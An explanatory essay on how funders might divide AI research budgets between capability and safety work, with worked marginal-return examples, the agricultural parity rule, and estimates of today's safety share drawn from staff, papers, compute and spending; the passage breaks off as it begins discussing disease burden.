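# How funders might decide what share of AI research effort goes to safety

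## The allocation problem and what a formal method has to answer

Anyone with a fixed budget for artificial intelligence (AI) research has to decide how much to spend on making AI systems more capable and how much on making them safer. AI companies face this decision when they assign staff and computing power, governments when they design grant programmes, and philanthropists when they pick grantees. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI risk and economic growth, cites an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Whether 3% is too little or a third too much depends on what more money would achieve in each area. Economists have studied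 similar questions since the mid-twentieth century, mostly for crop research.

### What counts as capabilities and what as safety

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Examples include training a larger language model and searching for a training algorithm that reaches the same performance with half the computing power. Safety research is meant to lower the chance or severity of harm from AI systems. It includes testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and building tools that inspect a model's internal computations for signs of deception.

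Both definitions depend on what the research is meant to do, and intentions are hard to audit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. This makes abusive or dangerous output less likely, but it also makes the model a better assistant, which helps developers sell it. Classifying this work as safety rather than capabilities raises the reported safety share, even though the research is the same. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and measure computing power, but that it is harder to tell which kind of research it is used for, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability.

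Safety's share also depends on what is counted in the total. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers, with assumed shares of 50%, 5% and 45% in the reference case. Safety therefore gets 5% of all computing power but about 9% of the computing power used for research. The second figure is the relevant one for a funder splitting a research budget. Unlike a grant-maker, a company can also expand safety research by serving customers less, without cutting capabilities research.

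### The condition for the best split

Write *B* for the budget and *x* for the part that goes to safety. Let *S*(*x*) be the good that safety research does with that money, and *C*(*B* − *x*) the good that capabilities research does with the rest. The funder wants the largest possible sum of the two. If the next dollar would do more good in safety than the last dollar now does in capabilities, moving a dollar across raises the sum, and the funder should keep moving dollars until the advantage disappears. At the best split, then,

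*S*′(*x*) = *C*′(*B* − *x*),

where the prime marks the marginal return, the extra benefit from the next unit of money. In words: the next dollar does equal good in both programmes. Every formal method for dividing a research budget approximates this condition, some of them very roughly.

Suppose a funder has a budget of ten units, and each further unit spent on a programme does less good than the one before because the best projects get money first. The benefits below are invented.

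| Unit spent on a programme | Benefit in capabilities | Benefit in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 100 |
| 2nd | 18 | 40 |
| 3rd | 16 | 15 |
| 4th | 14 | 7 |
| 5th | 12 | 3 |
| 6th | 10 | 2 |
| 7th | 8 | 1 |
| 8th | 6 | 1 |
| 9th | 4 | 1 |
| 10th | 2 | 1 |

The funder spends the units one at a time, each where it does the most good. The first two go to safety, for benefits of 100 and 40. The next three go to capabilities (20, 18 and 16), then one more to safety (15), and the last four to capabilities (14, 12, 10 and 8). The funder ends with seven units in capabilities and three in safety, for a total benefit of 253. The last capabilities unit added 8 and a fourth safety unit would have added 7, so the marginal benefits are as close to equal as whole units allow.

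Safety is much the more valuable programme in this table. A funder who had to put all ten units into one programme would choose safety, for a benefit of 171 rather than 110. At the best split, safety supplies 61% of the benefit but gets only 30% of the money, because its returns fall sharply after the second unit. So an argument that safety matters enormously does not by itself imply that safety should get most of the budget.

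It doesn't imply the opposite either. If every number in the safety column is doubled, as if the stakes were twice as high, safety's best allocation rises from three units to four. If instead the first two safety units stay at 100 and 40 but the later ones fall more gently, to 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, it rises to six. In this example, how fast returns fall matters more than a doubling of the stakes, and it is also what funders know least about.

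In the table, giving safety four units instead of three lowers the total by only 1 point out of 253, so a funder with poor data can do almost as well with a method that gets close to the best split as with one that finds it exactly. Larger errors reduce the total much more, to 208 if safety gets one unit and to 110 if it gets none.

Agricultural economists encountered the same problem early. Alston, Norton and Pardey (1995) observe in *Science under Scarcity*, the standard handbook on the subject, that a rice programme in an Asian country will usually show a larger total return than almost any other programme simply because rice is such a big crop, while some smaller programmes may return more per unit of research. They also warn against setting budgets directly from a ranking. If rice scores twice as high as wheat, rice research should not necessarily get twice the money, because the score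 doesn't show how returns change as a programme grows. A funder has to compare specific changes, such as a 10% increase for one programme paid for by cuts to the others.

The condition has exceptions. If the first dollar in one programme would do less good than the last dollar in the other, the weaker programme should get nothing, and marginal returns never become equal. Returns can also rise before they fall. A safety team of two researchers without access to large models may achieve almost nothing, while a team of thirty with access may achieve a lot. In that case, marginal returns can be equal at a bad split as well as a good one, so the funder has to compare the total returns from different splits. Alston and colleagues describe a related uncertainty about long-neglected fields, where the easy discoveries may still be available, so new money would achieve a lot, or the field may lack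 the skills and experience to use new money well. Both explanations are plausible for AI safety, and they imply different budgets.

### Ruttan's two questions, and a third

A marginal return is how much the next dollar advances knowledge or technology, multiplied by how much that advance is worth. In 1982, the agricultural economist Vernon Ruttan asked what the possibilities are of advancing knowledge or technology if resources go to a particular commodity, problem or discipline, and what the new knowledge or technology will be worth to society if the research succeeds. *Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology* quotes him as saying that no system for allocating research money can avoid judging both, however intuitive or formal its methods.

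Ruttan also held that only scientists at the leading edge of a problem can say with any authority what research might achieve, while judging the value of success requires formal social and economic analysis, as Fuglie, Wiebe and colleagues (2022) recount in *Quantitative Analysis to Inform Priorities for International Agricultural Research*. Scientists' intuitions about social value are no more reliable than planners' intuitions about scientific promise. In AI, someone who builds deception detectors can judge whether another team would produce a reliable one within three years, but that expertise gives them no special authority on how much society should pay for it.

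This division of labour is sensible, but the people who know most about what a programme could achieve often work in it. Alston and colleagues point out that scientists who know the purpose of such an exercise may have an interest in a high answer. They suggest checking estimates against past results, having peers review them, and later holding scientists to their forecasts. The first of these is the hardest to do for AI safety. Fuglie and colleagues could draw on a review of nearly 150 studies of crop technologies from the CGIAR, a global network of agricultural research centres. The review put the cumulative gains since 1960 at $638 billion for rice and only $0.3 billion for bananas and plantains. Some of that gap exists because the centres spent more on some crops than on others, but the figures are still evidence about where research has worked. Safety research has no comparable record,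 partly because nobody can observe a catastrophe that research prevented.

Fuglie and colleagues added a question about the funder to Ruttan's two, asking whether there is a compelling need, or a unique role, for this kind of institution to do the research. They reasoned that a public body should not duplicate or crowd out work that others would do anyway. For instance, private firms had already raised yields of hybrid maize in developing countries, which weakens the case for public money there even though maize is an important crop. The usual argument for public funding is that private researchers cannot capture enough of the benefit to make the work profitable. On its face, that argument fits much of safety research better than it fits capabilities research, since a company can sell a more capable model, while a lower risk of catastrophe also benefits people who never buy anything from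 the company.

The table shows how much this can change. Suppose other funders have already paid for seven units of capabilities research and one of safety, and a philanthropist can fund the remaining two. Another unit of capabilities research would bring 6, while two more units of safety research would bring 40 and then 15. The philanthropist should spend everything on safety, even though the best safety share for the field as a whole is still 30%. Each funder therefore shouldn't simply copy the best share for the field.

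### Where formal priority setting came from

In the late 1940s, economists at the US Department of Agriculture and the University of Chicago tried to explain the growth of American farm output and found that land, labour and capital accounted for only part of it. Ruttan recounts this in a foreword to the handbook by Alston and colleagues. Economists attributed much of the rest to new technology, and the technology to research, and they learned to estimate the rate of return on past research. By the early 1970s they were applying the same tools to research that had not yet begun.

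Changes in funding then put pressure on managers to defend their choices to donors, often with little evidence. International support for agricultural research in poor countries expanded in the 1970s, and research budgets tightened in the 1980s. The CGIAR's revenue and spending grew by 8% a year from 1975 to 1990 and by 1.35% a year from 1990 to 2005, according to Bantilan and Keatinge (2007), in *Considerations for Determining Research Priorities*. In 1984 Scobie wrote a guide for managers of public programmes who lacked data and knew that gathering more would itself use up research money. Formal methods were meant to replace precedence, the habit of taking last year's budget and adjusting everything slightly. Precedence gives researchers continuity, but it keeps funding exhausted lines of work and leaves out new fields.

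Allocating research effort in global health posed a further difficulty, because a year of healthy life, unlike a crop, has no market price, and the diseases of poor countries attract little commercial research. Health researchers therefore developed measures of the health lost to each disease and ways of pooling expert judgment about which studies would reduce that loss.

*Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology*, an international assessment, reports that research organisations use formal methods only occasionally, because they are slow and expensive and some effects are difficult or impossible to quantify. It adds that funding a project with little chance of success can cost more than the analysis would have. Bantilan and Keatinge found that research organisations had mostly adopted simpler techniques, on the reasoning that errors in the data far outweigh errors from an imprecise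 procedure. Alston and colleagues recommend quantitative methods for choosing between broad programmes, but advise against them for choosing individual projects, where measurement is worse and close management can stifle good ideas. Dividing AI research between capabilities and safety is a choice between very broad programmes.

### The methods and a shared example

The simplest method is the parity rule, also called congruence, which funds each programme in proportion to the value of what it could improve; health funders can use disease burden, the health lost to a disease, instead of market value. Scoring models, including the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method, combine experts' ratings of research options on several weighted criteria. Economic surplus analysis estimates the combined gain to buyers and sellers when research makes something cheaper to produce, which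 suits capabilities research. For safety, the willingness-to-pay method starts from the most that people would give up to avoid a stated risk. Value-of-information analysis values research by how much its evidence would improve decisions. The most direct approach is to estimate what the next grant or researcher would add. All of these methods need to be corrected for spillovers, where work in one programme changes the results or risks of the other, and for additionality, the part of a funder's effect that would not have happened without that funder.

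These methods are easier to compare when they start from the same assumptions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction within the next ten years, and that the rest of a person's life is worth 180 years of average consumption to that person. The expected loss is then 1.8 years of consumption per person. The economic gains from more capable AI also arrive largely as consumption, so they can be measured in the same unit as the danger.

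Valuing a life at 180 times annual consumption is in line with official practice in the United States. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Dividing $10 million by 180 gives about $55,600, roughly the average American's annual consumption.

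The 1% figure is illustrative. *The Economics of p(doom)* places a 1% risk at the very bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates, and Gan works with scenarios in which the chance of a permanent loss of human control is 25% or 75%. If the chance of extinction were 25%, the same multiplication would give 45 years of consumption per person instead of 1.8. The example also counts only people now alive, so a funder who gives weight to future generations would start from a larger loss.

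If a safety programme cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, the gain would be 0.18 years of consumption per person, or about 66 days. The example shows what success would be worth, but not whether any programme could achieve it or how much it would cost.

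## How much AI research is safety research now

Recent estimates of safety's share of AI research range from about 1% when measured by money to about 8% when measured by papers at leading machine-learning conferences. Much of that range comes from differences in what people counted. Calculating a share requires figures for safety research and for all AI research in the same unit, and often only one is available. For instance, the most detailed count of safety researchers doesn't include a count of all AI researchers.

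### People

The AI safety workforce in 2025 was equivalent to roughly 1,100 people working full-time. About 600 did technical work, such as testing models and studying their internal computations, and about 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The same method gave estimates of 300 and 100 for these two groups in 2022.

These totals come from a list of about 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. The compiler found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then used each one's staff page and publications to guess how many people there worked on safety.

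Readers who knew the organisations thought some of the guesses were too low and others too high. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, estimated that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. The list gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 people, but one of its researchers thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the most advanced AI. The list also included one organisation twice.

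A bigger problem is that such a list misses people who work on safety outside safety organisations. These include professors in ordinary computer science departments and people who split their week evenly between safety and performance benchmarks, who should each count as half an FTE. The list also has few Chinese groups. One reader noticed that the new version had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true current technical count might be 50–100% higher than listed, or 900 to 1,200 people instead of 600. That inference is shaky because part of the revision came from a new method, which credits each organisation with its present staff in every year since its founding.

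By contrast, the non-technical total includes too much for a funder who is dividing a research budget. Of its 489 FTEs, 79 are at advocacy groups and 50 are at the European AI Office, a regulator. Much of the work at these organizations isn't research, though it may well make AI safer.

Company staff lists can be used to estimate what share of employees work on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, made what it calls a rough estimate for the companies building the most powerful models. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the column put the number of people working full-time on safety at about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

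The 11,000 staff include salespeople, lawyers and other non-researchers, so the total is too broad for calculating safety's share of research. If only half of them did research, including all 373 safety staff, the share would be 6.8%. The count of safety staff may also be too broad. Mentat points out that the counting method is undisclosed, and that alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust-and-safety work and policy are different jobs. Someone who bans abusive accounts, for example, works on safety but is not a safety researcher. The number of safety staff also varies widely by company, from about 200 at OpenAI to two or three at xAI.

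The list of organisations from six months earlier counts 25 people at OpenAI, rather than 200, and 105 across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It leaves out xAI. OpenAI is unlikely to have added 175 safety staff in six months. The list includes only teams that seemed to work full-time on technical safety or governance, so most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety staff. Replacing the 105 with Olson's 373 would raise the worldwide total from 1,100 to about 1,370.

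Headcounts also leave out the growing amount of work done by AI systems. Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### Papers

Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Over the whole period, 2,328 of 55,794 accepted papers, or 4.2%, were about safety. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which came too late in the year, but this probably matters little because the three conferences have had similar safety shares.

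This is the best of the paper counts, because the same procedure produced the numerator and the denominator. It understates safety's share in one respect, because it misses the preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts in which safety researchers publish a lot of their work. It also misses much capabilities research, which overstates safety's share, because leading companies rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model. The count treats every paper as equal, whether it took two students a summer or a large team a year.

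The 8.3% depends heavily on what counts as safety. The largest topics over the eight years were interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (657 papers), and alignment training, or training a model to behave as intended (457). Alignment training is as hard to classify as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Leaving it out lowers the eight-year share from 4.2% to 3.4%. Only 34 papers dealt with scheming and deception, and only 9 with control, which limits the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm. A funder worried mainly about a hostile AI system might count only these and a few related topics, which would put the share far below 1%.

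The share is smaller if we count only safety papers with a known connection to a safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available, or 16%, had such a connection. Applying that proportion to the 8.3% gives a share of about 1.3%. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the search for connections missed roughly a tenth of affiliations and covered only selected organisations. A broader definition of safety would raise the 8.3%, because papers on fairness or truthfulness, which many people would call safety, are counted in other classes.

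The same 16% suggests how much the list of organisations misses, since most safety papers now come from people with no visible tie to the organisations that specialise in safety. But some of these people may have written only one safety paper in a year of other work, so the number of papers can't be converted into FTEs.

*The state of global AI safety research*, a survey by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which maps scientific literature, gives an older and lower figure. It found about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO defines safety more widely than the conference count does, and prominent topics in its data include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, which the conference count puts in other classes. The wider definition should raise the share, but ETO also divides by a much larger total. Its 2% figure implies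 around 1.5 million AI articles, many times the number of papers that the three conferences accept. The dates also differ, and the number of safety articles a year quadrupled over ETO's period.

The 2% is therefore out of date, although it falls in the middle of the 1–3% that *The Economics of p(doom)* cites. Newer data from ETO cover 2019 to 2024 and list 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Of these, 6,772 have Chinese authors, so a list of organisations with few Chinese entries leaves out a substantial part of the field. The data don't include a total for all AI research, so they can't be used to update the 2%.

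Publications are a poor guide to how much of an individual company's research is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to judge from titles whether 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index were about safety. The estimated share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three.

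Readers gave good reasons to doubt the comparison. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site that Finke's program did not search, so the fall may partly reflect where the company publishes. DeepMind publishes a lot of AI research in the natural sciences, which lowers its safety share but doesn't reflect how it divides work on its main models. All three companies also keep most of their research on improving language models private, so a company could double its secret capabilities research without changing its published safety share. Finke concedes that the main fault is counting a blog post and a paper equally. The 90% confidence intervals for the companies also overlap or nearly overlap.

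### Computing power

Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026), less than the 9% implied by the reference case in Gan's model. The estimate appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes three measures for outsiders to follow: how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic chose the third partly because computing power is among the easiest inputs to verify, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

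The 6% is valuable because it comes from inside a company and is a share of research rather than of total use. But it covers only one company in one week. A large training run uses a great deal of computing power for a few months, so the safety share could be much lower during one than in a week without one, even if the amount of safety work stayed the same. Anthropic also decided for itself which jobs counted as safety, though it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures, which would help with this problem.

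According to IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share of computing power used for safety does not directly show how much effort goes into it. Studying how a small model represents false statements may require a few chips, while testing a new design for the next flagship model may require thousands.

Other companies' figures are harder to use. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If every 100 units of monitored work need 20 units of monitoring, monitoring takes 17% of the combined total. This is nearly three times Anthropic's research share, but the two numbers are not comparable because running a monitor may produce no new knowledge about how to make AI safe.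 A company that reported monitoring and research together could show a large safety share while doing little safety research.

A proposal for regular, audited disclosures shows how such categories would affect the result. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a made-up example in which a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 4% for other research such as safety, 4% for classifiers that screen for misuse, 19% for serving customers, and leaves most of the rest idle. The safety share could then be any of these:

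- 4% of all computing power, counting only research.
- 5.9% of research computing power (4 out of 68).
- 11% if the classifiers count as safety research too (8 out of 72).

They then show the same company after a deliberate slowdown, with capabilities research at 19% and other research at 11%. The safety share of research computing power rises from 5.9% to 37%, about sixfold, although the computing power for safety less than triples. Most of the increase in the share comes from the fall in capabilities research. A funder who wants more safety research should therefore look at the amount of computing power for safety as well as its share.

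Even complete figures from the leading companies would leave out much of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Outsiders still have to estimate how much computing power five of those developers use for research and for running finished models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out a method for doing so. This method gives a total for research, but working out the share that goes to safety also requires the companies to say what the research was for.

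### Money

Spending estimates are the weakest of the four, although money is what most funders have to divide. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on an online wiki, puts worldwide safety spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year and investment in capabilities at over $100 billion, which makes the safety share about 1%. According to the wiki, the figures depend heavily on how safety spending is defined. Another estimate on the same site puts current safety funding at about $500 million.

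The $100 billion denominator is also too large for calculating safety's share of research, because investment in AI includes the data centres that serve customers. In Gan's reference case, half of a company's computing power goes to capabilities research. If half of the $100 billion went to capabilities research, the safety share would be 1.4–2.4%.

The money companies have raised would be an even worse denominator. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, from the company's filing for its stock market listing, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, still had $131 billion of it, and had promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. Neither the money raised nor the future purchases show what the company spent on research this year. The filing also lists $8.945 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic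 Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026), but that figure covers the whole business.

The filing allows a rough check on the wiki's figure. If half of the expense, about $4.5 billion, went to research, and safety's 6% share in the July week was typical, Anthropic spent about $270 million on computing power for safety research in six months, or $540 million a year. That is over three-quarters of the wiki's lower figure for the whole world, and it excludes researchers' pay. If only a quarter of the expense went to research, the annual figure would still be about $270 million. The wiki's total probably leaves out much of what companies spend on computing power for safety, or predates the recent growth in that spending.

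A better total would add companies' spending on pay and computing for safety teams, government spending on safety institutes and research grants, and philanthropic grants. It would have to count a philanthropist's grant to a university lab only once, even if the lab also reports it as its own spending, and separate research from advocacy and regulation, as the headcount should.

Acknowledgments in published papers give a partial view of philanthropic funding. In the conference papers from 2019 to 2026, researchers credited Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 120 safety papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8. These counts don't measure dollars, but they suggest that Coefficient Giving has a much larger role in published safety research than any other philanthropic funder, so a change in its budget could noticeably alter the philanthropic total.

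### One company, four safety shares

A company's safety share can be high or low depending on the unit of measurement. Suppose a company loosely modelled on Anthropic, which had roughly 2,000 employees in February 2026 (Olson 2026, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*), has 500 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. Safety's share is then 20% of researchers but 5% of employees. The figure of 100 is an assumption, but it is plausible. The 2025 list includes 40 safety staff at Anthropic, and subtracting OpenAI's 200 and xAI's two or three from the count of 373 leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

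Over six months, the company spends $4.5 billion on computing power for research, 6% of it for safety. Each researcher costs another $500,000 in pay and overheads.

| What is counted | Safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Researchers | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| Computing power for research | $270 million | $4.5 billion | 6% |
| Research money (computing power and researchers) | $320 million | $4.75 billion | 6.7% |

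One in five of the company's researchers works on safety, but safety gets 6% of the computing power. The company could truthfully quote the first figure to job applicants, and a critic could respond with the second. Over the six months, each safety researcher uses $2.7 million of computing power, compared with about $10.6 million for each capabilities researcher.

The money share is an average of the other two research shares, weighted by cost. If *w* is the fraction of research money that goes on computing power, then

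money share = *w* × computing share + (1 − *w*) × researcher share.

Here *w* is 4.5/4.75, or about 95%, so the money share is 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 20%, or 6.7%. Because computing power costs much more than people, the money share stays close to the computing share. Moving 50 capabilities researchers to safety without moving any computing power would raise safety's share of researchers from 20% to 30%, but would raise its money share only from 6.7% to 7.3%. Doubling safety's computing power by taking it from capabilities research would raise the money share to 12.4%.

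These shares don't show whether the company neglects safety, because they could have either of two explanations. Its safety researchers may need less computing power than other researchers, as Anthropic suggests is usual, or they may need more than they can get. A funder could find out which applies by asking safety teams what experiments they had postponed for lack of chips.

For a university group or a small charity that mostly pays salaries, *w* is much lower and safety's share of spending stays close to its share of researchers. So a government that funds universities and a company that runs its own data centres can have similar shares of researchers working on safety but spend very different shares of their money on it.

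### The range of current shares

The table below gives the main estimates, with the numerator and denominator of each. If a source gives only the share and one of these quantities, the other can be calculated.

| Unit and date | Numerator | Denominator | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2025 | About 1,100 FTEs at safety organisations worldwide | No matching count | None |
| People, March 2026 | About 373 safety staff at four companies (Mentat, relaying Olson) | More than 11,000 employees of all kinds | 3.4% |
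| Papers, 2017–2022 | About 30,000 safety articles, widely defined (ETO) | About 1.5 million AI articles | 2% |
| Papers, 2026 | About 1,000 safety papers at ICLR and ICML | About 12,000 accepted papers | 8.3% |
| Papers, 2026, narrow definition | Those with a known tie to a safety organisation or funder | The same 12,000 papers | About 1.3% |
| Computing power, July 2026 | Safety work at Anthropic in one week (EconoTimes) | Anthropic's research and development computing power | 6% |
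| Money, all AI investment | $700 million to $1.25 billion a year (EA Crux Project) | More than $100 billion a year | About 1% |
| Money, research only | The same $700 million to $1.25 billion | About $50 billion for capabilities research, by assumption, plus safety | 1.4–2.4% |

A reasonable range for the current safety share is 1–8%. The low end comes from spending estimates and narrow definitions of safety, and the high end from conference papers. Calculations that need a single starting point can use 5% of research money, a convenient round number. It is higher than the worldwide estimates, which probably miss company spending, and lower than the 6.7% for the model company, whose real counterpart is better known for safety than most of its rivals.

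Although the range is wide, it can still be used to test some proposals. Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of the budget to go to safety. With the total budget fixed, that minimum would mean about four times as much safety research as now if the current share is 8%, about seven times if it is 5%, and 33 times if it is 1%.

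## Funding in proportion to what is at stake: the parity rule and disease burden

The parity rule gives each research programme a share of the budget equal to its share of the value at stake. If a country's rice harvest is worth twice as much as its cassava harvest, rice research gets twice as much money. AI funders can compare the expected gains from more capable systems with the expected losses from dangerous ones. The rule is easy to apply because it requires no forecast of what any project will discover, but that is also the main reason economists distrust it.

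### Deriving the rule

Let *V*ᵢ be the value of whatever programme *i* could improve, and *R*ᵢ the money spent on the programme. Suppose its benefit is

*V*ᵢ × *k* × ln(*R*ᵢ),

where ln is the natural logarithm and *k* is a constant. With a logarithm, every doubling of the budget adds the same benefit, so going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. If *k* is 0.1, each doubling improves the crop, or whatever else the programme studies, by about 7% of its value.

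For this benefit, the marginal return on funding programme *i* is *V*ᵢ*k*/*R*ᵢ. At the best split, the next dollar does equal good in every programme, so *V*ᵢ*k*/*R*ᵢ equals the same number, λ, for all of them. Rearranging gives *R*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ*k*/λ. Since *k* and λ are the same for every programme, the best budgets are proportional to *V*ᵢ.

Suppose a funder has $40 million to spend on research into two crops, one worth $300 million and the other $100 million. Under the parity rule, the funder spends $30 million on the first and $10 million on the second. With *k* at 0.1, another dollar would then return $1 in either programme. If the funder had split the money equally, another dollar would have returned $1.50 in the larger crop and 50 cents in the smaller one, so moving money to the larger crop would have raised the total return.

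One of the two assumptions behind this result is that *k* is the same everywhere, meaning that doubling the money brings the same percentage improvement in every programme. If *k* differs between programmes, the best budgets are proportional to *V*ᵢ*k*ᵢ, so a programme whose research is twice as productive gets twice as much money for the same stakes.

The other assumption is that returns fall at exactly the rate a logarithm implies. Suppose instead that the benefit is *V*ᵢ*k*ᵢ*R*ᵢ^*b*, with *b* between 0 and 1. The marginal return is then *bV*ᵢ*k*ᵢ*R*ᵢ^(*b* − 1). Setting it equal across programmes gives

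*R*ᵢ proportional to (*V*ᵢ*k*ᵢ)^(1/(1 − *b*)).

With *b* = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a programme with four times the stakes should get sixteen times the budget. If *k* is 1 and the stakes are 4 and 1, budgets of 16 and 1 give marginal returns of 0.5 × 4/√16 and 0.5 × 1/√1, which both equal 0.5. Returns fall slowly here, so extra money achieves more in the higher-stakes programme even when its budget is already much larger than the other's. The higher-stakes programme gets nearly the whole budget as *b* approaches 1, while the formula returns to simple parity as *b* approaches 0.

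Returns can also diminish faster than logarithmically. If the benefit is *V*ᵢ*k*ᵢ(1 − 1/*R*ᵢ), which levels off at a ceiling, the exponent is one-half, and fourfold stakes justify only twice the budget. Parity is therefore correct only when returns diminish logarithmically. It gives the bigger programme too little if they diminish more slowly and too much if they diminish faster.

In the earlier ten-unit example, safety research would bring a benefit of 171 if it got the whole budget, and capabilities research would bring 110. A funder who mistakenly treated those totals as the stakes would give safety 61% of the money, or about six units, which is twice the best allocation. The total benefit would then be 235 instead of 253, a 7% loss, which is much smaller than the loss from giving safety nothing.

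### Crops in 103 countries

The hardest practical step is deciding what to count as *V*. Fuglie and colleagues worked this out for agricultural research in 103 low- and middle-income countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They left out China, Brazil and the countries of southern South America, partly because these have strong research systems of their own.

Each commodity's value is its average annual harvest in 2017–2019 multiplied by a world average farm-gate price, the price a farmer receives. Cereals were worth $312 billion a year, or 24.6% of the total for the main commodity groups, and roots, tubers and bananas $125 billion, or 9.8%. Under simple parity, each group's share of research funding would equal its share of that total.

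Many donors care more about a dollar earned or saved by a poor family than by a rich one. To reflect this, Fuglie and colleagues multiplied each country's output by the proportion of its people living on less than $1.90 a day. A $10 billion crop then counts as $4 billion in a country where 40% of people are that poor, and as $0.5 billion where 5% are. These weights raise the share for roots, tubers and bananas from 9.8% to 16.5%, because people in sub-Saharan Africa grow and eat so much cassava and yam. However, every crop in a country gets the same weight, so a luxury fruit from a poor country gets the same boost as its staple food.

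The researchers also used a model of the world food economy to estimate what would happen if yields in one commodity group rose 25% by 2030 while the others stayed level. They then applied the parity rule to the predicted effects instead of to the value of the harvest. The table gives each group's percentage share of the research budget under four definitions of value.

| Commodity group | Market value | Poverty-weighted value | Income gained | Hunger reduced |
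|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereals | 24.6 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 49.8 |
| Roots, tubers and bananas | 9.8 | 16.5 | 7.9 | 11.7 |
| Fruit and vegetables | 25.1 | 23.0 | 43.6 | 11.8 |
| Livestock | 29.9 | 23.7 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Oil crops, pulses and cash crops | 10.7 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 26.7 |

Changing the objective from income to hunger raises the share for cereals from 21.6% to 49.8% and cuts the share for fruit and vegetables by almost three-quarters. In the model, higher cereal yields add $340 billion to incomes and reduce the number of people at risk of hunger by 160 million. Higher fruit and vegetable yields add twice as much income but reduce the number at risk by only 38 million. Livestock gets nothing under the hunger objective because higher livestock yields put slightly more people at risk in the model.

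An AI funder has a similar choice between measuring consumption and measuring lives saved. If it measures consumption, cheaper software and a prevented catastrophe both count. If it measures lives saved, most office software counts for nothing, so capabilities research gets credit mainly for medicine and other life-saving uses, and safety's share goes up. The parity rule doesn't determine which measure is right.

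Neither version of the crop exercise includes the cost of raising yields by a given amount. Fuglie and colleagues therefore proposed that donors first use parity to divide money among broad programmes, adjusting for evidence about where past research had been productive. Programme managers would then compare the costs and benefits of individual projects, as the managers of roots, tubers and bananas research had already done for 33 projects.

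The CGIAR had worked in a similar way in 1992. McCalla, who chaired its technical advisory committee, and Ryan, who headed one of its centres, describe that exercise as a "modified congruence approach", congruence being another name for parity. According to FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, the planners began with a baseline allocation and adjusted it with several weighted modifiers. They then varied the weights to see how much the allocation changed, a sensible precaution given how much the shares in the table change.

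### Disease burden and research money

Health researchers measure disease burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or poor health. A death with 30 years of life expectancy left counts as 30 DALYs, and ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health count as two. A country's disease burden is the total for everyone in it.

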